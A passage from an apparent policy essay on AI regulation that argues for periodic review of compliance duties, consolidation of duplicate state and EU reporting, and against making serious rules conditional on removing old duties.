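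Regular review matters because procedures tend to grow. US law has long required federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before going ahead. O'Keefe and Frazier cite a 2014 government report that put the average time for these studies at 1,675 days, more than four and a half years. Reviewers of an AI rule should count the hours companies spend on each duty and give the engineers who do the work an anonymous survey, without involving their managers. They should also check what officials did with the results, since engineers can be wrong about whether a report is useful.

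Lawmakers should remove useless duties before or while adding new ones, because the same few people often have to do both. Duplicate reporting is the easiest place to start. If a federal law leaves state laws in force, a developer may have to send nearly the same report to California, New York, Washington and the EU. The governments could agree to accept one report, with an extra page for anything only one of them requires. No government would have to weaken its rules, and engineers would have more time for testing.

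But Congress shouldn't make a serious rule conditional on removing old duties, because companies could then delay the rule by arguing over which duties are useless. In the worked example, if contempt for the weak rule lowers willingness to comply by 20 points, the loss is 1.25 units. The loss from delaying the serious rule by two months is slightly larger.
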